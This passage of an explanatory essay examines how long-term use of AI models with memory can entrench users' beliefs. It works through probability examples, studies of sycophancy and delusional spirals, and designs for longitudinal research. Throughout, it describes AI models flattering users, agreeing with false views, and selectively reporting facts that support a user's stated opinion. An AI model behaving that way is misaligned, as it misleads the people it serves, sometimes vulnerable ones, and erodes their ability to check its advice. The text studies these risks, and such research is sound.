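An assistant that gives way more often also removes the evidence that would make its user cautious. Suppose a woman regularly asks whether she was right in an argument, and she is right half the time. The assistant agrees with her in 90% of the cases when she is right and 30% of those when she is wrong. If it agrees, the probability that she is right rises from 50% to

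0.9/(0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

Now suppose a memory profile makes the assistant agree with her 75% of the time when she is wrong, up from 30%, the change that Jain and colleagues measured for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The same calculation gives 0.9/(0.9 + 0.75), or about 55%, so she now learns almost nothing from its agreement. She will see only that the assistant used to disagree with her 40% of the time and now does so 17.5% of the time. She may conclude that she has become wiser or that it has come to understand her, and either conclusion would lead her to trust its agreement more.

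Her deference could in turn affect the assistant. If she repeats its opinion of her brother in a later chat, the software may save the opinion as hers, and the assistant may then agree with something it wrote. *Alignment Drift in Long-Term Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) proposes a theory of this process, in which the system comes to rely more on its own earlier reasoning and less on what the user is saying now. The paper has no data to test the theory.

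There is some evidence of such a loop within single conversations. Sharma and colleagues found that when Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, the user usually asked for confirmation, received it and built on it, and most of these conversations escalated. Conversations in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions mostly stayed at the same level. These users deferred heavily, coming back for each new verdict or message to send, but they didn't obviously give up more each time.

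Outside evidence can interrupt the loop. A friend might tell the woman that she was unfair to her brother, although people in the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues became slightly less inclined to ask friends for advice after using a sycophantic assistant. A programmer who trusts bad code often finds out within minutes, when the program crashes, but the woman may not learn for years that her brother had a good reason for what he did. That information will reach the assistant only if she brings it up.

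## Can a shared way of seeing a problem become fixed?

A user and an assistant can settle on one description of a person without either checking it. This entrenchment of framing can happen even if the assistant is honest and the user is careful, because each step looks reasonable by itself.

### One colleague over five months

In Elena's first week at a new job, a colleague named Marcus answers two of her proposals with one-line objections. She tells her assistant that she has a hostile colleague and asks how to reply. The assistant knows only what she has said about Marcus, so it works from her description and drafts a calm, firm reply. This is sensible, since an assistant that questioned every premise would be tiresome to use.

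The software then saves a note that Elena "has a hostile colleague, Marcus". The note leaves out the two one-line objections, which were the only evidence for this. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of when long-term memories do harm, describes the simplest set-up, in which the model receives every saved note in each new session.

In the second month, Marcus emails to ask for figures by noon, and Elena asks the assistant what he is up to. Most people reading the email without background would think he needed the figures. The assistant has the note, so it suggests that he may be putting pressure on her. Elena did not mention hostility this time, so it seems to her that the assistant has reached the same view independently. She answers that he is doing it again, and the software changes the note to "ongoing hostility from Marcus".

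By the fourth month, she is sending Marcus guarded replies that the assistant drafts and copying in her manager, and he has become colder. He does treat her coldly now, but her emails helped to cause it. In the fifth month, she asks whether to request a transfer, and the assistant cites months of hostility in its answer. The case against Marcus consists of two short objections, a request for figures, and his reaction to being treated as an enemy.

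### How ten echoes turn 60% into 99%

Suppose that after the first week Elena thinks it 60% likely that Marcus is hostile. As odds, that is 60/40 = 1.5. New evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if he were hostile than if he were not. Over the next few months, the assistant refers to his hostility ten times. If she treats each reference as an independent opinion with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, her odds become

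1.5 × 1.5^10 ≈ 86.5,

which is a probability of 86.5/87.5, or about 99%.

If she recognises the references as echoes of her own description, she gives them a likelihood ratio of 1, because the assistant would have made them whatever Marcus was like, and she stays at 60%. The middle column of the table shows the result if she discounts the echoes heavily but not completely.

| Echoes so far | Counts each as independent (ratio 1.5) | Discounts most of each (ratio 1.1) | Recognises each as an echo (ratio 1) |
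|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 1 | 69% | 62% | 60% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% | 60% |
| 10 | 99% | 80% | 60% |

The echoes also make it harder to change her mind. Suppose Marcus stays late to help her fix a mistake, which is five times as likely if he is not hostile. If she were 60% sure that he was hostile, this would lower her confidence to 23%. If she is 99% sure, it lowers her confidence only to about 95%, and she may decide that he helped because he wants something.

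The assistant's first reply may deserve some weight. If Elena pasted in the two objections, the assistant could compare them with a lot of writing about how people behave at work and give a second opinion of sorts. Her mistake is to count that opinion again each time the assistant repeats it. The ratio of 1.5 is invented, and real people may discount repetition more or less than she does.

### When the assistant learns from the people it advises

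*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes the same kind of double-counting across a whole population. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy observations and an AI's opinion. They treat the AI as an independent source, but the AI formed its opinion partly from theirs.

Let λ₁ be the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated belief and λ₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's, where 1 means treating the other's belief as being as trustworthy as one's own. With one AI and N − 1 people, the group locks in to a false belief if

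(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

For one user and one assistant, N = 2, so the condition is λ₁λ₂ > 1. If both weights are 0.7, an echo shrinks by about half with each round trip between the user and the assistant, and new observations eventually correct any early mistake. If both are 1.2, the echo grows by 44% each time, and early impressions outweigh the user's later observations, no matter how many there are. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough for echoes to grow, although Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to trust each source less as a group gets larger.

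In this model, the AI learns from people through training. For a single user, stored memory could play a similar role. A high λ₁ is plausible because Elena's assistant has no other source of information about Marcus. Qiu and colleagues expect personalisation to replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of lock-in among 167,062 people who used GPT models through a public website over a year. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downwards when the site switched to new versions of the models, which would fit a feedback loop through training. They describe this as early-stage evidence. It concerns the range of ideas people brought up, so it does not show that any one user became harder to persuade.

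### Can a perfectly rational user be misled?

Elena's mistake suggests that better reasoning would protect her. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, tested this idea by simulating a user who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She wants to know whether something is true, such as whether vaccines are safe, and starts at 50%. Each round has four steps:

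1. She states an opinion, chosen at random according to her current belief. At 70%, she says "safe" seven times in ten.
2. The assistant looks up two facts. Each has a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth and a 40% chance of pointing away from it.
3. An impartial assistant reports one of the two at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
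4. She updates her belief.

The assistant behaves sycophantically in a share π of the rounds. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each value of π and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer. Each fact has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, so a user who believes the assistant is impartial reaches 99% once the facts for the false answer outnumber those against it by 12.

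With an impartial assistant, this hardly ever happened. Even at π = 0.1 it was significantly more common, and at π = 1 it happened half the time, because the assistant then only repeated whichever opinion she had stated first. The assistant did not aim to convince her of anything. An assistant that made up facts at random, without regard to her opinion, misled her less often.

Preventing the assistant from inventing facts helped but did not solve the problem. When the user states the false view, the chance that at least one of the two true facts supports it is

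1 − 0.6² = 0.64.

A truthful sycophant can therefore back her up in 64% of those rounds, compared with 40% for an impartial assistant. In Elena's case, the assistant could do this by mentioning the one curt line in a friendly email.

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows that the assistant may be sycophantic and gradually works out how sycophantic it is. She did much better, but when π was between 0.1 and 0.5, she still became falsely certain more often than with an impartial assistant. At higher values, the flattery was so obvious that she stopped learning from it. An assistant that told only selected truths misled her more often than one that also made things up, probably because selection is harder to detect.

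The paper's title slightly overstates its result. The user who spirals half the time reasons perfectly, but from the false assumption that the assistant is impartial. Probability theory limits how often an informed user can be misled. If she starts at 50% and understands how her source works, she can reach 99% certainty in a falsehood at most once in 99 times, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considered possible. Most of the danger in this model therefore comes from misplaced trust. Chandra and colleagues point out that a rate below 1% would still affect many people if hundreds of millions used such an assistant.

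Their other assumptions make spirals easier. The user hears from nobody else for 100 rounds, never checks a fact and never loses interest. The rounds have no set length, so 100 of them could represent one long evening or two years of weekly questions.

Experiments with people have had mixed results. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), participants tried to discover a rule about numbers. Those who worked with an ordinary GPT model became more confident between the first and third rounds, by 5.4 points on average. Participants who saw random examples of the true rule discovered it more often, since some examples contradicted their guesses. Elena's situation is close to that of the GPT group, because her assistant seldom shows her anything that doesn't fit their view of the problem.

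*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* found the opposite of an echo chamber. People who consulted its standard model, which was measurably sycophantic, made more similar choices, and more accurate ones where there was a correct answer. Making the model more sycophantic weakened this convergence but didn't reverse it. People also became more confident, which is reasonable if they became more accurate. The paper acknowledges that topics tied to a person's identity could turn out differently, and a feud at work may be one of them. The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues covered personal conflicts, but the changes it found were in people's social lives generally, not in their view of one particular person.

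### Conversations of people who reported delusions

The most detailed records of people and chatbots building a belief together come from cases that went badly wrong. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Many came from a support group, and journalists referred others.

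The researchers had a language model check every message for 28 features. It found delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots'. In 36.3% of their messages, the chatbots restated what the user had said. They often then extended the idea and told the user how important it was, so they could present a speculative remark as a discovery. One person began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe that the chatbot was a sentient version of a character.

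Some users carried the shared story from one session to the next themselves. One asked for a message that would preserve the chatbot's personality, pasted it into many new conversations, and kept revising it. The chatbot then told the user that the message had produced "emergent behavior". The pasted message served as a manual substitute for cross-session memory, so a user can restore a frame after a new chat has cleared it.

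A sample this small and selected can show that such spirals happen and how they unfold, but not how common they are, because the 19 cases could come from ten thousand vulnerable users or from ten million. It also cannot show that sycophancy caused the spirals, because Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no delusions and so had no comparison group. If chatbots were just as sycophantic towards people who came to no harm, the 70% figure would be little help in identifying who is at risk. The language model's labels are also uncertain, because they matched those of human raters moderately well overall but hardly at all on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities.

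Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used the same 19 people's logs in *The Dynamics of Delusion* to study who was influencing whom, so their findings do not count as independent confirmation. They estimated how much a delusional message from either side raised the odds of another one later, and how quickly that influence faded.

| Influence | Initial strength (log-odds) | Half-life (turns) | Average contribution (log-odds) |
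|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| User's own earlier messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | 0.39 |
| Chatbot's own earlier messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | 1.09 |

Users strongly affected the chatbot's next reply, but the effect soon faded. Over whole conversations, the largest influence on the chatbot was what it had already written. A contribution of 1.09 log-odds roughly triples the odds (e^1.09 ≈ 3.0). Mehta and colleagues conclude that a chatbot's consistency with its own earlier replies does more to sustain a delusion than its agreement with the user. If the same holds for milder beliefs, a saved summary could be a particular problem, because it would bring the assistant's earlier wording into a new session that would otherwise start without it.

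A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs much better than one in which they did not. But this kind of analysis shows only that one party's messages help to predict the other's, and a manic episode that got worse over several days could drive both. The influences also fade quickly. With a half-life of 2.5 turns, about 6% of a message's effect remains after ten turns, so a delusion lasts only if new messages keep renewing it. Mehta and colleagues counted turns of conversation, so their half-lives do not show how much of a belief survives from one week to the next.

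### Does a model's stance last?

Elena's assistant can maintain a shared way of seeing a problem only if the model keeps using it. Three studies of related questions seem to have conflicting results on whether a model that has shifted in one direction stays there.

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, found that drift levels off. In one task, a model had to keep rewriting a passage in a formal style while new instructions pushed it to be chatty. In others, models played customers with fixed goals. At each turn, the researchers compared the model's probabilities for the next words, q, with those of a reference model, p, using the divergence

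D = Σ q(y) log(q(y)/p(y)),

which is 0 when the two are identical. Over eight to ten turns, D fluctuated around a stable level instead of rising. Reminding the simulated customers of their goals lowered it by 6–12% on average.

To show that something was pulling the models back, Dongre and colleagues fitted the change in drift, D, from one turn to the next as a + bD. A negative b means that high values tend to fall, and the stable level is −a/b. In the rewriting task without reminders, the three estimates of b were −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43. But purely random fluctuations around a fixed level also give a b of about −1, because an unusually high value is normally followed by an ordinary one. The results are therefore better evidence that drift did not build up than that something corrected it.

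In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions, had them debate or read, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its answer in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. Reading long political texts changed 27.2% of Grok 4's answers. The models' stated positions changed early in a conversation, while their choices of action kept changing as it went on.

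The reading results are more relevant to framing, since changing one's answer after hearing a good argument is not a fault. When Geng and colleagues blanked out the sentences most related to a question, the shift usually remained. They infer that the overall slant of a text mattered more than any one fact in it. That would fit Elena's assistant, which interpreted an email about figures in light of a note about hostility. But this check covered only six texts and two models. The researchers also measured beliefs immediately afterwards, so they do not know how long the shifts last.

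Chen (2026), in *Pole-Anchored Measurement of Relational Positioning*, measured the assistant's stance towards the user on a 100-point scale, from encouraging the user to turn to other people to presenting itself as the user's only support. Chen initially instructed small open models from the Qwen and Yi families to take one stance or the other, then replaced that instruction with a generic one and continued both conversations with identical neutral messages. The two stances stayed about 60 points apart. Deleting the relevant turns from the history removed their effect, but continuing the conversation did not.

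The measure works only for clear cases. Human raters agreed well on extreme replies (α = 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and hardly at all on those in between. Letting an automatic judge read the whole conversation did not help. "I'm here for you" may comfort one user and isolate another, and the words alone do not show which. Chen's result therefore covers only strong stances, while most everyday conversations probably fall in the middle range. Such a stance doesn't have to start with an instruction, since it also persisted when Chen used a generic assistant to continue an existing conversation that already encouraged dependence.

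The three findings conflict less than they appear to. Chen's stances also stopped strengthening, after about six turns, at a level that depended on the earlier conversation. Levelling off is reassuring only if the stance the model settles on is acceptable, because a model that steadily describes Marcus as hostile would also show no further drift.

All three studies kept the earlier text in the model's context, and their longest conversation had 36 turns, which a user could finish in an evening. In a relationship that lasts for months, each new chat replaces the old text with a few stored lines. The memory experiments found that such lines can make a model more agreeable, but none of these three studies tested whether stored lines preserve a view of a particular person from one month to the next.

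### Common ground or a fixed frame?

Shared descriptions are also much of what makes a long relationship useful. Elena should not have to explain who Marcus is every time she mentions him. If he really is bullying her, an assistant can help by remembering each incident and not making her argue her case from the beginning.

If Elena reports ten separate incidents, each 1.5 times as likely if her colleague is hostile, she is right to end up about 99% confident. But the arithmetic gives the same result if she counts ten repetitions of the same interpretation as separate evidence. An outsider who saw only her growing confidence and the assistant's growing agreement couldn't tell which had happened without tracing where each piece of evidence came from.

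Reconsidering a shared view is easier if the stored note records what happened. Elena can reread "Marcus objected to two proposals in one line each" and interpret it differently after she learns that he writes to everyone that way. If the note were only "Hostile colleague", it would leave out the details she needs to reconsider her view.

Another way to tell whether the frame has become fixed is to see how the assistant responds to contrary evidence. Suppose Elena tells it that Marcus stayed late to help her. If the note is useful common ground, the assistant understands the story without further explanation and still changes its advice in response. If the frame has become fixed, the assistant explains the favour as a tactic. Similarly, a doctor who knows a patient well can miss a new illness. The assistant could at least ask Elena what Marcus wrote.

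## Which study designs could show that the relationship itself is the cause?

A simple way to look for a longitudinal risk is to compare people who have used an assistant for years with people who have just started, though the two groups usually differ in more than tenure. Anthropic (2026) made such a comparison in its March Economic Index report, which covers a week of Claude conversations from February. Claude judged conversations successful about 5 percentage points more often for people who had signed up at least six months earlier than for newer users. The gap was about 3 points when the company compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also adjusted for model, country and type of use.

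Practice may have made these users better at getting what they want. They may also have been more capable from the start, because people who adopt a technology early differ from those who wait (self-selection). Anthropic acknowledges this possibility, and also that its data exclude everyone who signed up a year earlier and then quit. Studies of harm face the same problem. If long-time users are lonelier, perhaps lonely people were more likely to sign up early or to stay.

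Cause and effect can also run both ways. *Memory-Driven Self-Disclosure and Relational Turning Points* (2026) followed people over several sessions with an AI. Those who felt that it remembered them disclosed more in the next session. But people who had felt familiar with it, enjoyed a session or disclosed a lot were also more likely to feel remembered the next time. A single survey would have shown that feeling remembered goes with disclosing more, and researchers might have attributed the whole link to the AI's memory.

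The assistant and its mix of users keep changing. Between November 2025 and February 2026, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of Claude's use and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Anthropic links these shifts partly to an influx of casual users and partly to student holidays, so they could have happened without any individual user changing their habits. The company also released a new model at about the time it took the February sample.

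### Tenure, calendar time and starting date

Even perfect records would leave a further problem, because

tenure = today's date − start date.

Anyone who knows two of these knows the third. Suppose an outcome such as loneliness depends on all three, measured in years:

loneliness = α × tenure + β × date + γ × start date.

Here α is the effect of another year of use, β is the yearly trend that affects everyone, and γ is the difference between people who start in consecutive years. For any number k, the coefficients α + k, β − k and γ + k predict the same loneliness for every person on every date as α, β and γ do, because the three changes cancel out.

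Suppose loneliness is 2 points higher for each extra year of tenure. Each year of use might add 2 points. Or use might have no effect, while everyone gets 2 points lonelier each year and, at any given time, people who started a year later are 2 points less lonely. No survey could distinguish these explanations, however many people it included.

| Comparison | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The same people, one year later | α + β |
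| Long-time users and users who started a year later, on the same date | α − γ |
| People with equal tenure, surveyed a year apart | β + γ |

The third quantity always equals the first minus the second, so the three comparisons give only two equations for three unknowns. Following the same people for longer does not help. If a company makes its model more flattering during the study, β includes the effect of that change, and researchers would see it mixed with the effect of tenure.

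The identity hides only steady trends. If loneliness jumps among both new and old users in the week of an update, the update is a much better explanation than tenure. Differences between users who joined at different times can be just as misleading. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined 1,712 users of a practice platform who were active both before and after ChatGPT's release. These users did not shift towards the style of practice associated with AI, but people who joined later arrived with different habits, so the platform's average would have changed even though its established users had not.

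Researchers can solve the problem by choosing people's start dates at random. The groups are then alike on average, γ is zero, and the comparison in the second row measures α alone. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference*, develop this approach for online product tests. On day t, they compare people who have had a new feature since day 0 with people who get it that day:

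learning effect after t days = average of the day-0 group on day t − average of the day-t group on day t.

They then combine this with similar pairs, such as people who started on day 1 and on day t + 1, giving more weight to the more precise ones. In simulations based on 41,768 users' clicks, this made the confidence interval half as wide as using one pair for each length of exposure. Their tests lasted two weeks at most. A year-long version would have to keep some people from using the assistant until their assigned start date, which is more realistic for a new feature than for AI as a whole.

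### Who is left after a year?

Imagine that 1,000 people start using an assistant and 200 of them come to harm within a year. Half of those 200 stop using it, and so do a fifth of the other 800. The remaining users are 100 people who were harmed and 640 who were not, so the rate of harm among them is

100/(100 + 640) ≈ 13.5%.

The true rate of harm is 20%, but a survey of current users would find a lower rate because it would miss half of the people the product harmed. This would happen even though nobody has recovered and the product is no safer. The rate among the 260 users who left is 38%, so researchers need to find and question them too.

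This bias can also run the other way when the harm is dependence, because dependent users may be less likely to leave than everyone else. If only a tenth of the 200 left, 180 dependent users would remain alongside the 640 others, and the survey would put the dependence rate at 22%. Surveys of current users therefore tend to understate harms that make people leave and overstate harms that make them stay.

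Zhang and colleagues surveyed Character.AI users twice, a year apart, and included people who had stopped using the app. Of the 439 who answered the second survey, 108 had stopped. Those who had used the app more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using it, and the odds nearly doubled with each standard deviation of intensity. But 743 of the original 1,182 did not answer the second survey. The researchers applied a statistical correction, which depends on assumptions about the people who did not respond. It suggested that people who were more likely to respond for unmeasured reasons also tended to be more engaged with the chatbot.

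Even a properly randomised test can miss a loss when users leave. Simionato and colleagues simulated a streaming service that shows advertisements between programmes. Clicks per active user rose at first (+0.32), and the estimated long-term effect was close to zero (+0.02). But the advertisements drove people away, and the total value of clicks over users' remaining time with the service fell (−0.70). A company that averaged only over active users would have kept the advertisements.

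### Trials, field studies and simulations

Mitchell and colleagues divide longitudinal research into controlled trials, field studies and simulations. Trials can isolate an effect, but they usually last only weeks, and people may talk differently when they know researchers are reading. Field studies capture ordinary use by many kinds of people, but they usually can't establish a cause, and companies hold most of the data. Simulations put nobody at risk but become less realistic as they get longer. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining the three. Eight designs within and between these categories are particularly relevant to long relationships.

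| Design | What researchers compare | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Starting new users | People given an assistant and people given another activity | Early dependence, beginners' skills |
| Deactivation | Existing users who stop and those who carry on | Dependence, lost contact with others |
| Changing the memory | Long-time users with intact, hidden or rewritten notes | Framing, the assistant's deference |
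| Staggered access | Users who get a feature early and late, on the same date | Users' deference |
| Model replacement | Users who lose a model and similar users who do not | Attachment to one assistant |
| Cohort analysed as a trial | People who begin heavy use and similar people who do not | Dependence over years |
| Replay | Replies to one question with more or less of a real history | Framing, the assistant's deference |
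| Simulated users | Versions of an assistant over many artificial sessions | Framing and deference failures before release |

A trial in which people start using an assistant shows the effect of adopting one. Researchers can observe the first weeks of use, when habits may change fastest, but they learn nothing about the third year unless the trial lasts that long. People paid to use an assistant may never make it part of their lives, as happened with most of the Replika users Guingrich and Graziano recruited. Zhao and colleagues also point out that such trials will become harder to run as more people start using AI.

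Deactivation studies don't have to wait years for long relationships to form, because their participants already have them. This makes deactivation a good way to test for dependence. It is a poor way to test for framing, because Elena could go two weeks without her assistant and still believe that Marcus was hostile.

Zhao and colleagues had their control group stop for one day instead of not at all, so that both groups would feel they were taking part in the same experiment. Among people who finished, 81% of the 14-day group complied fully, compared with 92% of the one-day group. They compared everyone by randomly assigned group, which keeps the groups comparable but probably understates the effect of actually stopping. If only full compliers benefited, the average fall in loneliness of 0.10 standard deviations would mean a fall of about 0.10/0.81 ≈ 0.12 for them.

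### Why stopping does not undo starting

It is tempting to read a deactivation study backwards and conclude that if people become less lonely when they stop, the assistant must have made them lonelier by the same amount. The two effects involve different comparisons:

effect of adopting = (using after a year) − (never having used)

effect of stopping = (stopped after a year) − (still using after a year).

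The effects of starting and stopping are equal and opposite only if someone who stops returns to the state she would have been in without the assistant. Suppose a woman's loneliness would have been 50 out of 100 if she had never used one, and is 54 after a year of use. If her friends have drifted away in the meantime, stopping might lower it only to 53. The study would then show an effect of 1 point, although adoption had raised her loneliness by 4. If stopping instead prompts her to call everyone she knows, her loneliness might fall to 48, and the study would show an effect of 6 points.

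People also build routines around an assistant. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that some users had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks and designing work processes around its output. When they lost the model, they could no longer use those processes, a disruption that people who had never adopted it did not face. The measured effect of blocking access therefore includes this disruption as well as release from whatever the assistant had been doing.

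Two weeks after the block ended in the deactivation trial, the 14-day group felt more competent and more in control of their lives than the one-day group, by 0.18 standard deviations on each measure. Neither difference had been significant on the last day of the block. If stopping only removed the effects of use, any differences should have faded when people went back to their assistants.

### Changing the memory or releasing it in stages

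Researchers could leave the assistant in place and change only what it has stored. They might recruit people with two years of history and randomly assign each person's notes to be left alone, hidden from the assistant for a month, or rewritten to record events without interpretation. Elena's rewritten notes would still include Marcus's one-line objections to two proposals, but not the description of him as "hostile". The groups would have similar habits and would have used the assistant for similar lengths of time, so a difference in the advice they got would come from the notes.

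Hiding the assistant's notes about its users would not show how much the users' own habits contribute, because those habits would remain after a reset. The effect of hiding the notes might also fade as people told the assistant the same things again. Users would probably notice that the assistant had forgotten them, and might trust it less for that reason alone. Rewriting the notes would be less disruptive, so it is the better way to test the effect of their framing.

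Companies could run a similar experiment whenever they release a feature. Suppose a company randomly divides its users into three equal groups and gives them a new kind of memory in January, April and July respectively. In mid-June, the first group has had it for about five months, the second for two and the third not at all. All three have had the same model updates. Comparing the first two groups shows whether an effect grows with exposure, for example whether users check fewer and fewer answers. From July, there is no group without the feature to compare against, but the groups still differ in how long they have had it.

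Without a random order, researchers would have to use difference-in-differences, the method used in the study of Chinese students. Google left out Europeans when it gave free users Gemini's memory, so researchers could compare Europeans with everyone else. But the two groups may have been changing at different rates anyway.

### When a company replaces the model

Removing a model can serve as a natural experiment, much as the closure of a doctor's practice did in Denmark. Researchers could follow people who relied on GPT-4o and similar people who used another model, then compare how each group changed when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. This would be a good test of attachment to one particular assistant. But people who still used GPT-4o in February 2026 had chosen it after newer models came out, so they probably differed from other users in many ways.

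The timing of the loss is also unclear. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) records that OpenAI announced the February retirement on 29 January. Some users may therefore have begun to grieve or leave two weeks before the model was withdrawn. The paper also cites a notice that the system could switch to a different model partway through an emotional conversation, so some people who had chosen GPT-4o may have been talking to another model at the moments that matter most for attachment.

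Replacing a model also changes several things at once. Many of the complaints in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* were about work the new model did worse. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) treats the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a considered judgement about lost abilities. A rise in distress after the switch would fit both accounts. A company could distinguish them by retiring a model on randomly chosen dates, with notice, and giving some users a replacement that kept the old manner.

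### Treating a cohort as a trial

Few trials will last long enough to study several years of use, so much of the evidence will have to come from people who chose for themselves. Epidemiologists reduce the resulting errors by describing the trial they would have liked to run and then imitating it with existing records, a method called target trial emulation. For an assistant, it could work as follows:

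1. Pick a date and include everyone who meets the entry rules on it, such as adults who have used the assistant only occasionally.
2. Sort them by what they do next, for instance whether they begin using it daily within a month, and start following everyone when that month ends.
3. Match or weight the groups so that they were similar beforehand in loneliness, health, work and whatever else the records contain.
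4. Count what happens to everyone from then on, including those who quit.

Sorting people into groups at the start of a study avoids the common mistake of classifying them by how long they eventually used the assistant. Under that classification, someone who is harmed and quits in the third month counts as a short-term user. Long use then looks safe because only people who got through the early months could become long-term users.

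*Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) comes fairly close to this approach. It compared Reddit users who had taken up AI companions with three other groups of Reddit users, before and after. The result depended on the comparison group. For example, companion users' interactivity on the site was 18.3% lower than one group's and 8.7% higher than another's. In a trial, random assignment would provide a suitable comparison group, but here the researchers had to choose one. They also could not adjust for events missing from the records, such as a breakup that both lowers someone's mood and leads them to a companion app.

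### Replays and simulated users

Researchers can avoid self-selection when studying the assistant's side of the relationship by asking a model the same question with and without a real conversation history, as Jain and colleagues did. Because the question and the model stay the same, a consistent difference between the replies must come from the added text.

Researchers could use the same method to test the effect of tenure by giving a model the last month of a two-year history, then the last six months, then all of it. They could also remove only the first month, in which the user called her manager controlling after a bad week. If the advice about her manager changes when that month is removed, the early label is still influencing the advice.

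In a replay, however, the user cannot respond. If the assistant had disagreed with her in March, she would have written something different in April, and the rest of the history would have changed too. A replay therefore measures how stored text affects a reply, but it can't show how two years of agreement affect a person. In the study by Jain and colleagues, GPT 4.1 Mini had also written the assistant's half of every history, so the other models were continuing conversations that they might have handled differently. Six participants deleted a total of 14 queries, and people may well delete the most revealing ones.

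Simulated users can respond to an assistant, and developers can test versions on them that would be too dangerous to try on people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that most current simulators cover only a few sessions and produce unrealistic events over longer periods. Simulators may also rely on stereotypes when given a demographic profile, and they cannot reveal a risk that is missing from their training data. A more basic problem is that simulating how a user changes over a year requires assumptions about how real users change, which is what researchers want to find out.

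Simulations are more reliable for finding faults in the assistant, such as a stored description that gets harsher with every update. They can also test a study's statistical methods before anyone enrols. Simionato and colleagues added effects of known size to real click records, then checked whether their method could recover those effects.

### Equal use, different continuity

A problem that appears after 200 sessions with one assistant could come from the relationship or from the amount of AI use. To separate the two, researchers have to keep the amount of use the same and vary how much each session continues from the last.

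Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, came closest to this. They analysed 992 people who discussed personal relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. They randomly assigned each person to a model that received summaries of their earlier conversations, a summary of a survey they had filled in beforehand, or neither. The survey group helps separate the effect of knowing about a person from the effect of building up a shared history. From session to session, participants felt closer to the AI and rated it as more competent and useful, with no detectable difference in these trends between the three groups.

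As the days passed, the number of personal details in the memory group's messages grew faster than in the group without personalisation, although the memory group did not describe their conversations as more intimate. Akbulut and colleagues treat this result as exploratory, but if it holds up, studies that rely only on questionnaires would miss this increase in disclosure.

After the first session, people in the memory group were less inclined to take the model's advice than those without personalisation (d = −0.35), although the model had nothing to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions may have caused this, because only the personalised models had been told how to tailor their replies. A trial that measured advice-taking only at the end might have attributed the difference to memory.

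Five days is also very short for a relationship. The four-week trial in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* randomised memory too, but not the number of sessions. A fuller trial would randomise both, with three groups:

| Group | Amount of use | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| A | Little or none | None |
| B | Four sessions a week | Erased notes and a new name and manner every week |
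| C | Four sessions a week | One name, one manner and notes that build up |

If reliance on AI after six months averaged 40 out of 100 in group A, 46 in B and 52 in C, repeated use would account for the 6 points between A and B, and continuity for the 6 points between B and C. If continuity is the cause, the gap between B and C should be close to zero in the first week and widen later. A gap present from the first session more likely comes from the instructions or the assistant's manner.

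Both groups of regular users would need the same underlying model and the same instructions. Group B's assistants should also receive basic facts about the user, in notes about as long as group C's. Otherwise, group C might do better simply because its assistants are more useful. Without those facts, people in group B would also have to describe their problems again every week, and repeating a phrase like "my hostile colleague" could be enough to entrench it.

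Continuity may do harm by making people talk for longer, which a fixed schedule of four sessions a week would prevent. To capture this effect, researchers could let half of each regular group use the assistant as much as they like. The fixed half would show the effect of continuity at equal exposure, and the free half its total effect. People in both B and C could still develop the habit of asking an AI before anyone else, so the trial would measure what a particular, continuing assistant adds, not the full effect of years of use.

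This design can cover all three risks. To measure dependence, researchers could record how well people manage during a planned break from the assistant. For deference, they could plant harmless errors and count how many of them users catch. For framing, they could test whether people revise their view of a colleague when they read evidence that doesn't fit it.

### Consent, stopping rules and withdrawal

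A woman who agrees in January to use a warm assistant for a year cannot know how she will feel about it in September. By then she may want to continue because she has become dependent on it, in which case her wish to stay in the trial would be weak evidence that she should. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dynamic consent, which lets participants change what they share as a study goes on. Someone independent of the company and the research team could also ask them at intervals whether they want to continue.

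Conversations also contain details about people who never agreed to be studied. Researchers can remove names, or analyse messages on the user's device so that the full text never leaves it. A company that studies loneliness by releasing a feature to users in random order also has a duty to get their informed consent, because users who accepted its terms of service have not knowingly agreed to such a study.

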